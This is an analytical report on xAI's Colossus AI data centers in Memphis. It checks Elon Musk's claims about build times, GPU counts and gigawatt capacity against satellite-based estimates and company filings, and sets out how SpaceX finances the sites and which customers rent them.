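# xAI's Colossus data centers and Elon Musk's claims about their scale

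## What is Colossus, and how was the first cluster built in 122 days?

Colossus is a group of AI data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's company xAI opened the first, Colossus 1, in a former appliance factory in 2024 and began work on a larger group of buildings, Colossus 2, in 2025. xAI launched in July 2023 with the stated mission to "understand the universe", according to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024). It built Colossus to train its main product, Grok, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and now runs the sites through its AI arm, SpaceXAI.

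Training a model like Grok takes an enormous number of calculations on text and other data, so the hardware a company controls limits how large a model it can train and how soon it can finish. The largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, and the leading AI supercomputers have kept pace, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). More hardware does not guarantee a better model, but xAI had started late and had little of it. *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* (Hetzner, 2024) put the number of chips used for Grok 2 at about 15,000, while *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI 'Colossus'* (Buntz, 2025) gave 8,000. Musk's response was to move quickly, and he wrote in a post quoted in Semafor's *Elon Musk is winning the AI race* that "our fundamental competitiveness depends on being faster than any other AI company."

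### Chips and megawatts

Most AI computation happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. Colossus 1 began with one type, Nvidia's H100. A training cluster is a set of GPUs networked closely enough to train one model together. SpaceX calls such a set "coherent". One data center can hold several clusters, so its largest cluster may have fewer GPUs than the whole site.

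Sites also mix generations of chips, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements. Its running record of the site, *Colossus 1*, counts 30,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips as 76,000 H100-equivalents, about two and a half each.

Power figures usually refer to either IT power, which supplies the computing equipment alone, or facility power, which also includes cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI estimates that this overhead adds 20 to 50%. In the registration statement for its 2026 share offering, SpaceX describes the first cluster as approximately 100,000 H100s with 130 megawatts (MW) of "compute power", or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The H100 itself is rated at only 700 watts, and the rest powers ordinary processors, storage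 and network switches. Epoch AI accounts for this other equipment by multiplying the chip's rating by 1.82, which gives nearly the same figure, 1.27 kilowatts.

Cooling adds to the power requirement. Dylan Patel, who heads the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in July 2024 that xAI needed around 155 MW to run 100,000 H100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk powers new 'World's Fastest AI Data Center'* (2024). At that rate, every 10 MW of supply runs about 6,500 chips, so the site's power supply can be used to check claims that the cluster was "online".

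### From factory to cluster

The factory on Paul R. Lowry Road dates from 2013. Electrolux made appliances there until 2022, and an affiliate of the property firm Phoenix Investors bought it in December 2023 for $35 million, according to CommercialSearch's *SpaceX Pays $185M for Memphis Data Center*. xAI had leased the property by March 2024 and moved into the 785,000-square-foot building in early June, according to Ritter and Kirk (2025) in *Former Electrolux facility to house one of the world's largest supercomputers*. SpaceX bought the building in 2026.

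*Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* (Kennedy, 2024) gives the fullest description of the hardware. It is based on a tour sponsored by Supermicro, which supplied many of the servers, and approved by Musk's team, so it is a better guide to the layout than to performance. The basic unit is a rack of eight servers with eight H100s each, or 64 GPUs in all. A pump unit at the bottom of the rack pushes fluid through blocks mounted on the hottest chips. The fluid transfers its heat to water in the building's pipes, which carry the water to chillers outside and back. Fans cool the smaller parts, and a radiator in the rear door of each rack removes heat from the air they blow before it reaches the room, so xAI did not need to install massive air handlers.

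Each rack holds 64 GPUs, and eight racks form a group of 512. The first 100,000 GPUs filled four halls of 25,000 each, or roughly 1,560 racks in all. Dell supplied about half of the racks, according to a technical summary by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood.

Connecting the racks was arguably harder than filling them. GPUs that train one model must keep exchanging results, and a congested link can leave thousands of them idle. Many supercomputers connect their GPUs with a specialized network called InfiniBand. xAI instead chose a much faster version of the Ethernet used in ordinary offices. Each GPU has its own network card, and each server has nine links of 400 gigabits per second. NVIDIA (2024), which sold xAI both the chips and the network equipment, said its Spectrum-X system sustained 95% data throughput where standard Ethernet would reach 60%, but it provided no outside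 measurement to support the comparison.

Musk had described all 100,000 chips as sharing one network, but Lockwood passed on rumors that xAI had not designed the four halls to run as a single system. That would make Colossus 1 a large data center containing several clusters. Later evidence tends to support Musk, though it also comes from xAI. In February 2025 the company reported "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs", far more than one hall holds, but that wording doesn't make clear whether any single job was that large.

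After assembling the machine, the team had trouble getting it to work. Buntz, reporting on a company livestream from February 2025, lists mismatched firmware, cabling faults and cosmic rays that flipped bits in memory. The power draw of so many chips working in sync also jumped and fell within milliseconds, so the team put Tesla Megapacks, which are container-sized batteries, between the supply and the servers to absorb the swings.

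### When the count starts and stops

Musk announced in a post on September 2, 2024 that xAI had brought the 100,000-GPU cluster online over the weekend. "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days," he wrote. Counting back gives a start around May 3, and xAI's company page *Our gigafactory of compute* also puts the groundbreaking in May.

The 122 days leave out the search for a site, the lease, and perhaps nine days of groundwork, which is not unusual for a construction claim. Quartz reported that xAI had the lease by March, and that the head of the Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, said the company had been planning the facility with Memphis officials since that month. Satellite images show a new road on the site on April 24, which Epoch AI treats as the start of construction. The Chamber's *Velocity Meets Potency* (2024) first announced the project publicly on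 June 5, a month into Musk's count.

The completion date is harder to establish because Musk announced it twice. On July 22 he posted that the Memphis team had got "training started at ~4:20am local time" with 100,000 H100s on a single network, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk fires up the most powerful AI training cluster* (2024). The site did not have enough power to run that many. It was drawing 8 MW from the grid, and Patel counted 14 mobile generators of 2.5 MW each in satellite images, for a total of 43 MW. That would run about 32,000 H100s if xAI limited their power. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI's Memphis Supercluster has gone live* (2024) carried the same SemiAnalysis estimate and doubted that actual training had begun, since a new cluster needs debugging first. Epoch AI's figures for August 11 are lower still, at 25,000 H100s and 35 MW.

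Nvidia says 19 days passed between the first rack rolling onto the floor and the start of training. That figure refers to the July start, though it is easily misread as the time needed to install 100,000 chips. Musk was already using it in an interview that aired in July. The Stack's *Has Elon Musk's xAI broken a supercomputer deployment record?* quotes him as saying "from getting hardware to beginning training, it was only nineteen days". If training began on July 22, the first rack arrived around July 3, and the 19 days produced a partial cluster, probably about a third of the eventual size. That is still very quick, though The Stack found a faster installation, a 2022 machine of 16 units that the chip company Cerebras had running in three days.

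By early September the site had more power, but it is less clear how many GPUs it could run. The local utility had approved 50 MW from the grid. The site also had at least 18 portable generators, which the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, estimated could power 50,000 homes. The utility equated 150 MW with 100,000 homes, so the generators could supply about 75 MW, bringing the total to as much as 125 MW. By Patel's figure, that is enough for about 80,000 GPUs at full load. If every generator was one of the 2.5 MW units seen in July, the site could run only about 60,000. Servers do not always draw their full rated power, and operators can cap their use, so 100,000 chips could still have been switched on at once, but it is unlikely that they were all training at full power on September 2.

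Semafor's *Elon Musk's new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone* also supports this. It cited people with knowledge of the matter who said xAI had brought all 100,000 chips online at the same time only that week, in late September. Epoch AI, which relies partly on company statements, keeps September 2 as the date for 100,000 GPUs. The choice of date changes the result as follows.

| Counting from | To July 22 (Musk: training started) | To September 2 (Musk: cluster online) | To late September (all chips at once, per Semafor) |
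|---|---|---|---|
| April 24, first visible work (Epoch AI) | 89 days | 131 days | about 155 days |
| May 3, start implied by Musk's figure | 80 days | 122 days | about 145 days |
| June 5, public announcement | 47 days | 89 days | about 110 days |

Musk's figure of 122 days is therefore fair for the time it took to fill an empty factory with installed and partly running machines, but getting a 100,000-GPU cluster into full use took closer to five months.

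The claim about the expansion is less well supported. xAI says it doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in 92 days, but by its own timeline it finished in February 2025, 276 days after groundbreaking. The first phase's 122 days and the second's 92 add up to only 214, which leaves a gap of 62 days. A pause between the phases might explain part of the gap, but the doubling itself seems to have taken more than 92 days. Nvidia wrote on October 28, 2024, at least 96 days before the work ended, that xAI was already "in the process of doubling" the cluster. xAI may be counting from the arrival of the new racks or from some other point partway through the work. Epoch AI dates the 200,000 GPUs to February 17, about five and a half months after the first 100,000. They were a mix of 150,000 H100s and 50,000 newer H200s, although the company's page describes all 200,000 as H100s and elsewhere gives the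 number of H100s as 180,000.

### Was it fast?

SpaceX compares the 122 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW data center. That benchmark is for building on empty land, but SpaceX acknowledges in the same passage of its filing that xAI was "repurposing the shell of an existing factory". The quotes of 18 to 24 months that xAI says it got from others were also for new construction.

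Epoch AI's method for dating other projects gives a better comparison. When its analysts see a finished roof in satellite images, they assume by default that the building will first operate 150 days later, the typical time for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. xAI had a roof from the first day. It had some tens of thousands of GPUs running about 90 to 110 days after the first visible work, and all 100,000 after about 155 days, if Semafor's sources were right. So xAI reached first operation a month or two faster than usual, and had a cluster of record size fully running in roughly the usual time for first operation. This is impressive, but far less than the sixfold advantage that the two-year comparison implies.

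Rival projects allow a rougher comparison. SemiAnalysis estimates that firms such as Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI take around 15 months to build large training clusters, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt (1,000 MW) of facility power, but those campuses are several times the size of the first Colossus. Epoch AI also warns that companies define "operational" differently, some by the first power draw and some by the first working cluster. xAI did beat its own target, which Musk told investors in May 2024 was the fall of 2025, The Information reported.

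Because xAI reused the factory, it didn't have to clear land or build foundations, walls and a roof. The building also came with a cooling tower, air conditioning and heavy electrical feeds. If a greenfield project takes two years, including five months for the fit-out, xAI could skip or shorten the other 19 months of work.

But the old plant could not supply enough electricity or cooling. Its initial 15 MW was about a tenth of what 100,000 H100s need. xAI leased generators and, by its own account, a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States. It also needed the chips when every large developer wanted them, and Musk had reportedly asked Nvidia to prioritize deliveries to xAI and X over those to Tesla.

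Temporary equipment let xAI start running the GPUs before the permanent systems were ready, so much of the ordinary work of building a data center took place after the 122 days. Fortune (2025) reported that the Memphis utility was still working to meet xAI's initial power requests in December 2024, when the company announced a further expansion. The second substation was almost connected in March 2025, and a third was still under construction that October. The last of the air-cooled chillers went out of service by February 2026.

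### Colossus 1 today

In September 2024, Musk called Colossus 1 the most powerful AI training system in the world. Epoch AI agrees, measuring by site capacity. It puts Colossus 1 at 100,000 H100-equivalents and a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, at 80,000. Musk had promised investors at least four times the size of the biggest existing GPU clusters, but that comparison excludes Google's own chips, which are not GPUs. Colossus 1 remained the largest site until June 2025, when a data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, reached 300,000 H100-equivalents.

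xAI added the 30,000 B200s in July 2025. Epoch AI's estimate dipped that autumn, while workers were replacing chillers with cooling towers, and recovered in November. As of June 2026 it stood at 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 MW of IT power, all of it in use by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The number of physical chips is smaller. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 of the newer generation, at about 300 MW, and Anthropic's announcement gave more than 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 MW. With cooling and other overhead at Epoch AI's 20 to 50%, the whole facility would need between 410 and 510 MW at peak.

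## How big is Colossus 2, and do Musk's numbers hold up?

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power in June 2026, nearly three times as much as Colossus 1. With cooling and other overhead, it would need roughly 1.2 GW. Musk had announced it as a working gigawatt cluster in January 2026, when it had about a quarter of that power. Most of his claims about the site have come true late, and the length of the delay depends on what he was counting.

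### The chips and the build times

SpaceX gives the most detailed list of the hardware in its registration statement, which describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s with 210 MW of compute power and a second of 110,000 GB300s with 220 MW. Both chips belong to the Nvidia generation that followed the H100. A further phase was to add at least 220,000 GB300s and over 400 MW. Each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, compared with 1.3 for each H100 in Colossus 1, but does about two and a half times as much computing. Epoch AI therefore counts the full 440,000 chips as 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

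SpaceX also says that it brought the first cluster online in 91 days, "even faster" than the 122 days at Colossus 1, and the second in another 64, but it gives no start dates. Epoch AI saw workers clearing land next to the existing building in satellite images from February 28, 2025, and believes the first cluster was running by October 19, 233 days later. A 91-day count ending on October 19 would start on July 20, so SpaceX probably left out most of the work on the building, the cooling and the power supply. The cluster could have started some weeks before the October image, but the gas turbines were still not fully connected on September 8, 192 days after the clearing began. The 122 days for Colossus 1 were counted from groundbreaking, so the two figures don't show that xAI got faster.

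### Estimating power from satellite images

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data center's cooling capacity has to roughly match its computing load. Analysts can estimate that load by counting the chillers and fans in an image of the site and multiplying by the heat each type removes. Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2 in September 2025 and estimated that they could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each. By June 2026 there was enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power. A separate estimate, based on the site's gas turbines, gave about 900 MW.

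Epoch AI used this and company statements to build a timeline of IT power: 239 MW in both October 2025 and January 2026, 490 MW in April and 946 MW in June. As of August 12, 2026, it projected 1,531 MW for late February 2027, when it expected a third building to be ready.

The method has weaknesses. Cooling equipment limits how many chips a building can run, but an operator may install spare units or finish the cooling months before the chips arrive. It may also bring in mobile coolers. The 2027 projection depends on these, because the permanent equipment would support only about 1,390 MW. The images are also infrequent, so a cluster that started up in February might not appear in the record until April.

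A less obvious weakness is that the estimates depend partly on information from SpaceX. Epoch AI interprets the compute power in the filing as the power of the GPU servers, which makes its estimate of IT power about 14% higher. The June estimate of 946 MW assumes that SpaceX had finished its planned expansion, while the cooling alone supports a figure about 10% lower. The images are therefore good evidence that the site roughly doubled that spring and could run most of the chips SpaceX listed, but they can't show that every chip was installed.

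On its August 4 earnings call, SpaceX (2026) reported 1.4 GW of "nameplate compute" at the end of June 2026, up from 1 GW at the end of March and 400 MW a year earlier. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), gives the definition in SpaceX's quarterly report as the number of GPUs installed multiplied by their all-in power draw, excluding cooling, power losses and other facility load. The measure includes installed chips whether or not they are running, and it is not part of the audited accounts. The total for September 30 was 1.7 GW.

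These totals are higher than the sum of the parts SpaceX has listed. In the registration statement, SpaceX puts the two sites together at "approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power", but the two clusters at Colossus 2 account for only 430 MW. Colossus 1 would have to supply the other 570 MW, and outside estimates put it at 300 to 340 MW. SpaceX may have installed part of the next phase by then, or it may assume a higher power draw per chip. The gap narrows by June, when Epoch AI's figures for the two sites add up to 1.29 GW, compared with SpaceX's 1.4 GW. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the same 1.29 GW and 670,000 chips for the whole Memphis campus, and readers can easily mistake those figures for Colossus 2 alone.

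### Which gigawatt?

The table below applies four possible meanings of "gigawatt" to Epoch AI's estimates. It uses 340 MW for Colossus 1 throughout and multiplies IT power by 1.3 to include cooling and losses.

| Date | Colossus 2, IT power | Colossus 2, whole facility | Both sites, IT power | Both sites, whole facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0.24 GW | 0.31 GW | 0.58 GW | 0.75 GW |
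| April 2026 | 0.49 GW | 0.64 GW | 0.83 GW | 1.08 GW |
| June 2026 | 0.95 GW | 1.23 GW | 1.29 GW | 1.67 GW |
| February 2027 (projected) | 1.53 GW | 1.99 GW | 1.87 GW | 2.43 GW |

Musk's main claims about Colossus 2 compare with the evidence as follows.

| Musk's claim | Posted | Evidence at the time | When it came true, and on what reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550,000 GB200s and GB300s, with the first going online within weeks | July 2025 | No cluster running yet; 110,000 chips by October | 440,000 chips by June 2026; 550,000 probably by the end of September |
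| Almost 2 GW of training compute with a third building | December 2025 | 0.58 GW of IT power at both sites in January | No deadline given; SpaceX reported 1.7 GW for September 30, 2026 |
| First gigawatt training cluster, already operational | January 2026 | 0.24 GW of IT power, 0.31 GW with cooling | April for both sites with cooling; June for Colossus 2 with cooling |
| 1.5 GW in April | January 2026 | 0.49 GW of IT power in April, 0.64 GW with cooling | June for both sites with cooling; early 2027 for the IT power of Colossus 2 |

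The post about 550,000 chips is ambiguous. Musk wrote that "the first batch of 550k GB200s & GB300s" would start going online in a few weeks. If he meant that the first batch was 550,000 chips, his prediction was about a year too early. If he meant the first part of an order for 550,000, he was roughly right, since a fifth of them were running by October.

Musk and Epoch AI seem to number the third building differently. Musk said xAI had bought his third building, and he was probably counting Colossus 1 as the first. Epoch AI counts only the buildings at Colossus 2. Its third still had only half a roof in June 2026, so it is more likely a later addition than the building Musk said xAI had bought. Musk gave no deadline for the 2 GW, and SpaceX was close to it by the autumn of 2026.

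The January claim is much harder to defend. Musk wrote that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". No column in the first table reaches a gigawatt that month, even with both sites and all their cooling included.

Even on the timeline most favorable to Musk, Colossus 2 alone, which is what he was writing about, would have needed only about 0.64 GW in January. That timeline assumes that the 64 days SpaceX gives for the second cluster began as soon as the first cluster was running in October. The second cluster would then have come online around December 22, and Epoch AI's April figures would already have applied in January, when the two sites together would have needed about 1.1 GW with cooling. The earlier date is less likely, though, because the new cooling array for the first building was only "almost complete" in the image of January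 13.

Musk could also say that he was describing the capacity the site was designed for, which is common in the industry. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis called Colossus 2 the first gigawatt data center before its first cluster was complete. But Musk added that the cluster would be upgraded to 1.5 GW in April, which most readers would take to mean it had already reached 1 GW.

SpaceX repeated a version of the claim to investors in its registration statement, which calls xAI the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster" but doesn't define "gigawatt-scale" in that passage. The filing reaches 1.0 GW only by adding the two sites together, and it describes the chips at Colossus 2 as separate clusters of 210 and 220 MW. Fast links could join those clusters into one system, but the filing gives no example of a training job that used a gigawatt.

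### How much of this trains Grok?

A site's capacity sets an upper limit on the size of a training run, but runs can be far smaller. SpaceX rents out much of its computing power. On the August 2026 call, according to SpaceX, Musk said he expected "maybe 10%" of it to go to training Grok, and far more to be rented to other companies or used for inference, which means running finished models for users. Ten percent of the 1.4 GW that SpaceX reported for June is 140 MW, about as much as the first 100,000 H100s used in 2024. Newer chips do more with each watt, though, and if SpaceX reaches its target for 2027, 10% would be more than a gigawatt.

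xAI has published only rough information about individual models. It said in February 2025 that it had trained Grok 3 on Colossus 1 with ten times the compute of earlier leading models. For Grok 4, released that July, it used the same site, by then with 200,000 GPUs, for a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI has separately estimated that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in all. All of Colossus 2, as it stood in June 2026 and running at a third of its peak speed, could do that many in about eight days.

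Grok 5 is the first major version that SpaceX has tied to Colossus 2. In its filing, SpaceX says the site is "currently powering training" for Grok 5 but doesn't say how many chips the run uses. In August 2026, Musk expected to release the model before the end of the year.

### Thirteen gigawatts by the end of 2027

On the August call, Musk said he expected SpaceX to have over 2 GW by the end of 2026 and closer to 10 GW than 5 GW a year later. Cape Fear Advisors report that on October 20 he raised his end-of-2026 forecast to between 2.5 and 3 GW and said he would be "surprised" by less than 13 GW by the end of 2027. About 10 GW of that would come online during 2027, all of it on land, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026).

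In August, Musk said SpaceX was aiming for 20 GW of power and cooling by the end of 2027 and would probably get about 15 GW, because perhaps a quarter of the projects would be late. These figures don't measure how many chips will be installed. GPUs cost far more than the equipment around them, so it makes sense for SpaceX to have more power than its chips need.

To go from 3 GW to 13 GW in one year, SpaceX would have to add 2.5 GW every quarter. It added 0.3 GW in the third quarter of 2026. It seems to have sped up since then, and said on the October call that it was bringing roughly 200,000 GB300s online each month. Cape Fear Advisors assume 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per chip, so that would be 0.28 to 0.4 GW a month. A full year at this rate would add 3.4 to 4.8 GW, so SpaceX would still need to add capacity two to three times as fast.

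In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, SemiAnalysis analysts Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) consider the target possible. They counted 3.6 GW under construction in early November and more than 9 GW at sites they had identified. Their best evidence is the speed of construction. A new building at Colossus 2 called MiniHard, probably the one with half a roof in June, took about five months. They expect the next one, on a plot in Mississippi known as the Gun Range, to take four. If SpaceX can keep up that pace, it could start a building in the summer of 2027 and have it running by the end of the year. They expect Colossus 2 alone to add nearly 2 GW in just under a year. They also found construction at Starbase, SpaceX's rocket site in Texas.

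Even so, the 3.6 GW under construction and the 3 GW that Musk expects by the end of 2026 add up to at most 6.6 GW, and the two probably overlap. So SpaceX had not yet started building about half of the 13 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues also found more data center capacity on the way (over 9 GW) than power to run it (over 8 GW), and wrote that SpaceX often finds power for a site while already building it. SpaceX will probably add several gigawatts in 2027, which would be extraordinary for any company, but reaching 13 GW would require nearly every site to go well.

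Colossus 3, one of the largest proposed sites, doesn't have local approval yet. Musk announced the name on November 27, 2026, for a planned campus in Cochise County, Arizona, where SpaceX has requested up to 6 GW, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). The county had scheduled a vote for December 9, and the state's attorney general had asked it to wait.

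Two days later Musk posted that a new high-voltage connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that serves the region, would bring Colossus 2 almost 1 GW more power. When *SpaceX Colossus 2* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reported the post, the TVA had not given a figure or a date. Some of that power might replace the gas turbines already there, so the connection wouldn't necessarily support another gigawatt of chips.

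### A million GPUs, 50 million, and a terawatt

xAI is close to meeting the oldest of the long-range targets. In December 2024 the Greater Memphis Chamber announced that xAI would expand Colossus to at least a million GPUs. The two sites had about 670,000 in June 2026. At the pace SpaceX described in October, it would pass a million around the end of the year, though some of them may be outside Memphis. Colossus 2 alone passed a million H100-equivalents in June.

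In July 2025, when Colossus 1 had fewer than 300,000 H100-equivalents, Musk set xAI a goal of 50 million within five years. The two sites had about 1.4 million in June 2026. To reach 50 million by July 2030, SpaceX would have to multiply that by 36 in four years, or by about 2.4 each year. Its nameplate compute grew 3.5-fold in the year to June 2026, so it could grow more slowly than that and still reach the goal, though it would be growing from a much larger base. With the chips now at Colossus 2, 50 million H100-equivalents would need more than 40 GW of IT power. Musk's post assumed that chips would become more efficient, which would lower that figure.

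Terafab, a chip factory that SpaceX and Tesla plan to build in Texas, is much more speculative. Intel joined the project in April 2026. SpaceX describes the factory in the filing as "capable of producing 1 terawatt per year of compute hardware". A terawatt is 1,000 GW, or nearly 600 times all the computing hardware SpaceX had installed by September 2026. Cape Fear Advisors report that SpaceX now expects to make chips there in volume in 2028, but that is not the date for reaching a terawatt. Terafab is unlikely to help with the 2027 target, because Musk said in August that SpaceX would build its data centers exclusively with Nvidia chips.

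SpaceX also wants to put data centers in orbit. Musk said in August that SpaceX expected to start launching AI satellites in 2027, each essentially one of Nvidia's 72-GPU computers adapted for space. The company has proposed an orbital data center of up to a million satellites. The Federal Communications Commission has asked for public comment on the plan but has not given SpaceX permission to operate the data center, according to EconoTimes. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, each satellite would carry about 144 kilowatts of computing, and SpaceX would need around 7,000 satellites for one gigawatt. Its entire Starlink internet network had about 10,200 satellites in June 2026.

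## Who pays for Colossus, and who uses it?

Outside investors and lenders paid to build Colossus, because xAI's own sales covered only a small part of the cost. Since the summer of 2026, the largest known customer for Colossus has been Anthropic, a direct competitor of xAI that pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Those payments helped turn the operating loss at SpaceX's AI business into a small profit, but SpaceX still spends more than twice as much on new capacity as that business takes in.

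### Raising the money

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the share price and number of shares in each of xAI's funding rounds. Multiplying the two gives the size of each round, shown in the table alongside the main loans and SpaceX's own share offering.

| Date | Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Series B shares | $7.0 billion |
| 2024 | Series C shares | $6.0 billion |
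| June 2025 | Loans and notes | $5.0 billion |
| Mid-2025 | Series D shares | $6.4 billion, including $2.0 billion held by SpaceX |
| November 2025 and January 2026 | Sale and leaseback of AI hardware | $9.0 billion owed in March 2026 |
| Late 2025 to January 2026 | Series E shares | $20.0 billion |
| March 2026 | SpaceX bridge loan | $20.0 billion, mostly to repay older loans |
| June 2026 | SpaceX share offering | $75 billion planned |

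In its mid-2025 raise, xAI combined debt with equity. It took out $2 billion in loans and sold $3 billion of notes. Four-fifths of this debt carried a fixed interest rate of 12.5%, which is what lenders charge a risky borrower. SpaceX held almost a third of the Series D shares, so it was helping to fund Colossus months before it bought xAI.

xAI announced the Series E in January 2026, but it had already sold $13.5 billion of the shares by the end of December. SpaceX's accounts for the next quarter show enough new money from share sales to cover the other $6.5 billion. Series E investors paid $75.46 a share, more than six times the Series B price of $11.97.

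### Borrowing against the chips

In a sale and leaseback, a company sells equipment to investors for cash and then rents it back, and the investors have a claim on the hardware if the payments stop. xAI arranged its first such deal in October 2025 with Valor Equity Partners, whose founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. Press reports also named Nvidia as an investor in the vehicle that holds the chips, but SpaceX's description of the lease names only Valor.

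These deals can keep debt off a company's balance sheet, but only if they count as sales under US accounting rules. They don't if the lease runs for most of the equipment's useful life or the rent covers nearly all of its value, because the seller then still has most of the benefits and risks of ownership. Accountants call this a "failed" sale-leaseback, though the term refers only to the accounting treatment. The company keeps the chips on its books and records the investors' cash as a loan.

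Both of xAI's deals failed the test, and the repayment schedule suggests why. Apart from the bridge loan, nearly all of SpaceX's debt falls due in stages by the end of 2030, and SpaceX expects its servers to last only five or six years. SpaceX's debt totaled $29.1 billion on March 31, 2026. The two leasebacks accounted for $9.04 billion, small equipment loans brought that to $9.1 billion, and the bridge loan made up almost all the rest.

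### The SpaceX takeover

SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares on February 2, 2026. Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, though eligible staff could instead take $75.46 a share in cash, the price Series E investors had paid. Those terms value a SpaceX share at about $527, or $105 after a five-for-one split in May. At the $135 SpaceX expected to charge in its June offering, a Series E share would be worth about $97. Because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX accounts for them as if they had always been one company.

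SpaceX also took on xAI's debts, including $12.5 billion from X, formerly Twitter, which xAI had acquired in March 2025. X's debt dated back to Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. The added debt put SpaceX in technical default on an unused credit line, and its banks waived the breach a month later.

On March 2, the day of the waiver, SpaceX took out the $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan to cover a company until it arranges permanent funding. It used about $17.5 billion to pay off the X and xAI loans and notes, and paid nearly $1.2 billion in penalties for doing so early. Little of the loan was therefore new money for data centers, and more than two-fifths of the $29.1 billion total can be traced to Twitter. The main benefit was a lower interest rate. xAI's floating-rate loan had charged 7.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate, while the bridge loan charges at most 1.75 points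 above it.

SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* describes a much larger share offering in June, of 555,555,555 new shares at an expected $135 each, or $75 billion, with up to 83 million more to meet extra demand. SpaceX must repay the bridge loan from the proceeds within six months. Repayment leaves about $55 billion before fees, enough for ten months of AI investment at the pace of the third quarter of 2026.

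### What the AI business earns and spends

SpaceX reports the data centers, Grok and X together as one segment, which it renamed "Super Intelligence" in the autumn of 2026.

| AI segment, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.62 | 3.20 | 0.82 | 7.56 |
| Operating income or loss | −1.56 | −6.36 | −2.47 | 0.43 |
| Capital expenditure | 5.63 | 12.73 | 7.72 | 16.44 |

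Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. It reduces profit only gradually, because SpaceX spreads the cost of its servers over five or six years. Buying $10 billion of servers would lower the operating result by about $1.7 billion to $2 billion a year. The loss in 2025 grew mainly because research and development costs rose by $3.9 billion, including $1.7 billion more in GPU depreciation and $1.4 billion more for infrastructure and cloud computing.

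The SpaceX AI segment's revenue nearly tripled from $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. According to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), advertising brought in $538 million of the third-quarter total, and "solutions and infrastructure", which includes both rented computing and Grok subscriptions, brought in $7.02 billion.

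The AI segment's reported operating income of $431 million fits SpaceX's overall results. The company earned $2.79 billion in total, including $2.37 billion from its Connectivity segment, which is mostly Starlink. That leaves about $420 million for AI and rockets combined, so the rocket business must have roughly broken even.

### The tenants

SpaceX disclosed its contract with Anthropic on May 20, 2026. According to the filing, as quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brings the capacity into service. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports the three-year total. But either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice, so at any time SpaceX can count on only about three months of payments, or $3.75 billion.

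The contract covers capacity at both sites. Anthropic gets full access to Colossus 1, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, but its share of Colossus 2 is less clear. Particle.news' *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX $1.25 Billion Monthly for Colossus Compute* puts the whole deal at about 300 MW and 220,000 GPUs, which are the figures for Colossus 1 alone. At that size, Anthropic would be paying about $7.80 per GPU per hour, a very high price for a site filled mostly with H100s, so the payment probably also covers a substantial part of Colossus 2.

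Google also rents capacity from SpaceX. Its contract reportedly covers about 110,000 GPUs, as many as SpaceX installed in each of the first two clusters at Colossus 2.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, started as a partner. SpaceX planned to work with it on Grok and possibly train jointly owned models on Colossus. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, so Cursor's use of the data centers no longer counts as outside demand, but its sales to customers now add to SpaceX's AI revenue.

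Anthropic's full fee equals half of the AI segment's third-quarter revenue, so losing Anthropic would probably make the segment unprofitable again. Craig Moffett, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, argues that the AI investment boom will eventually need paying customers outside the technology industry, according to EconoTimes. SpaceX has not disclosed how much of its AI revenue comes from customers outside the industry.

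### A sound business or spare capacity?

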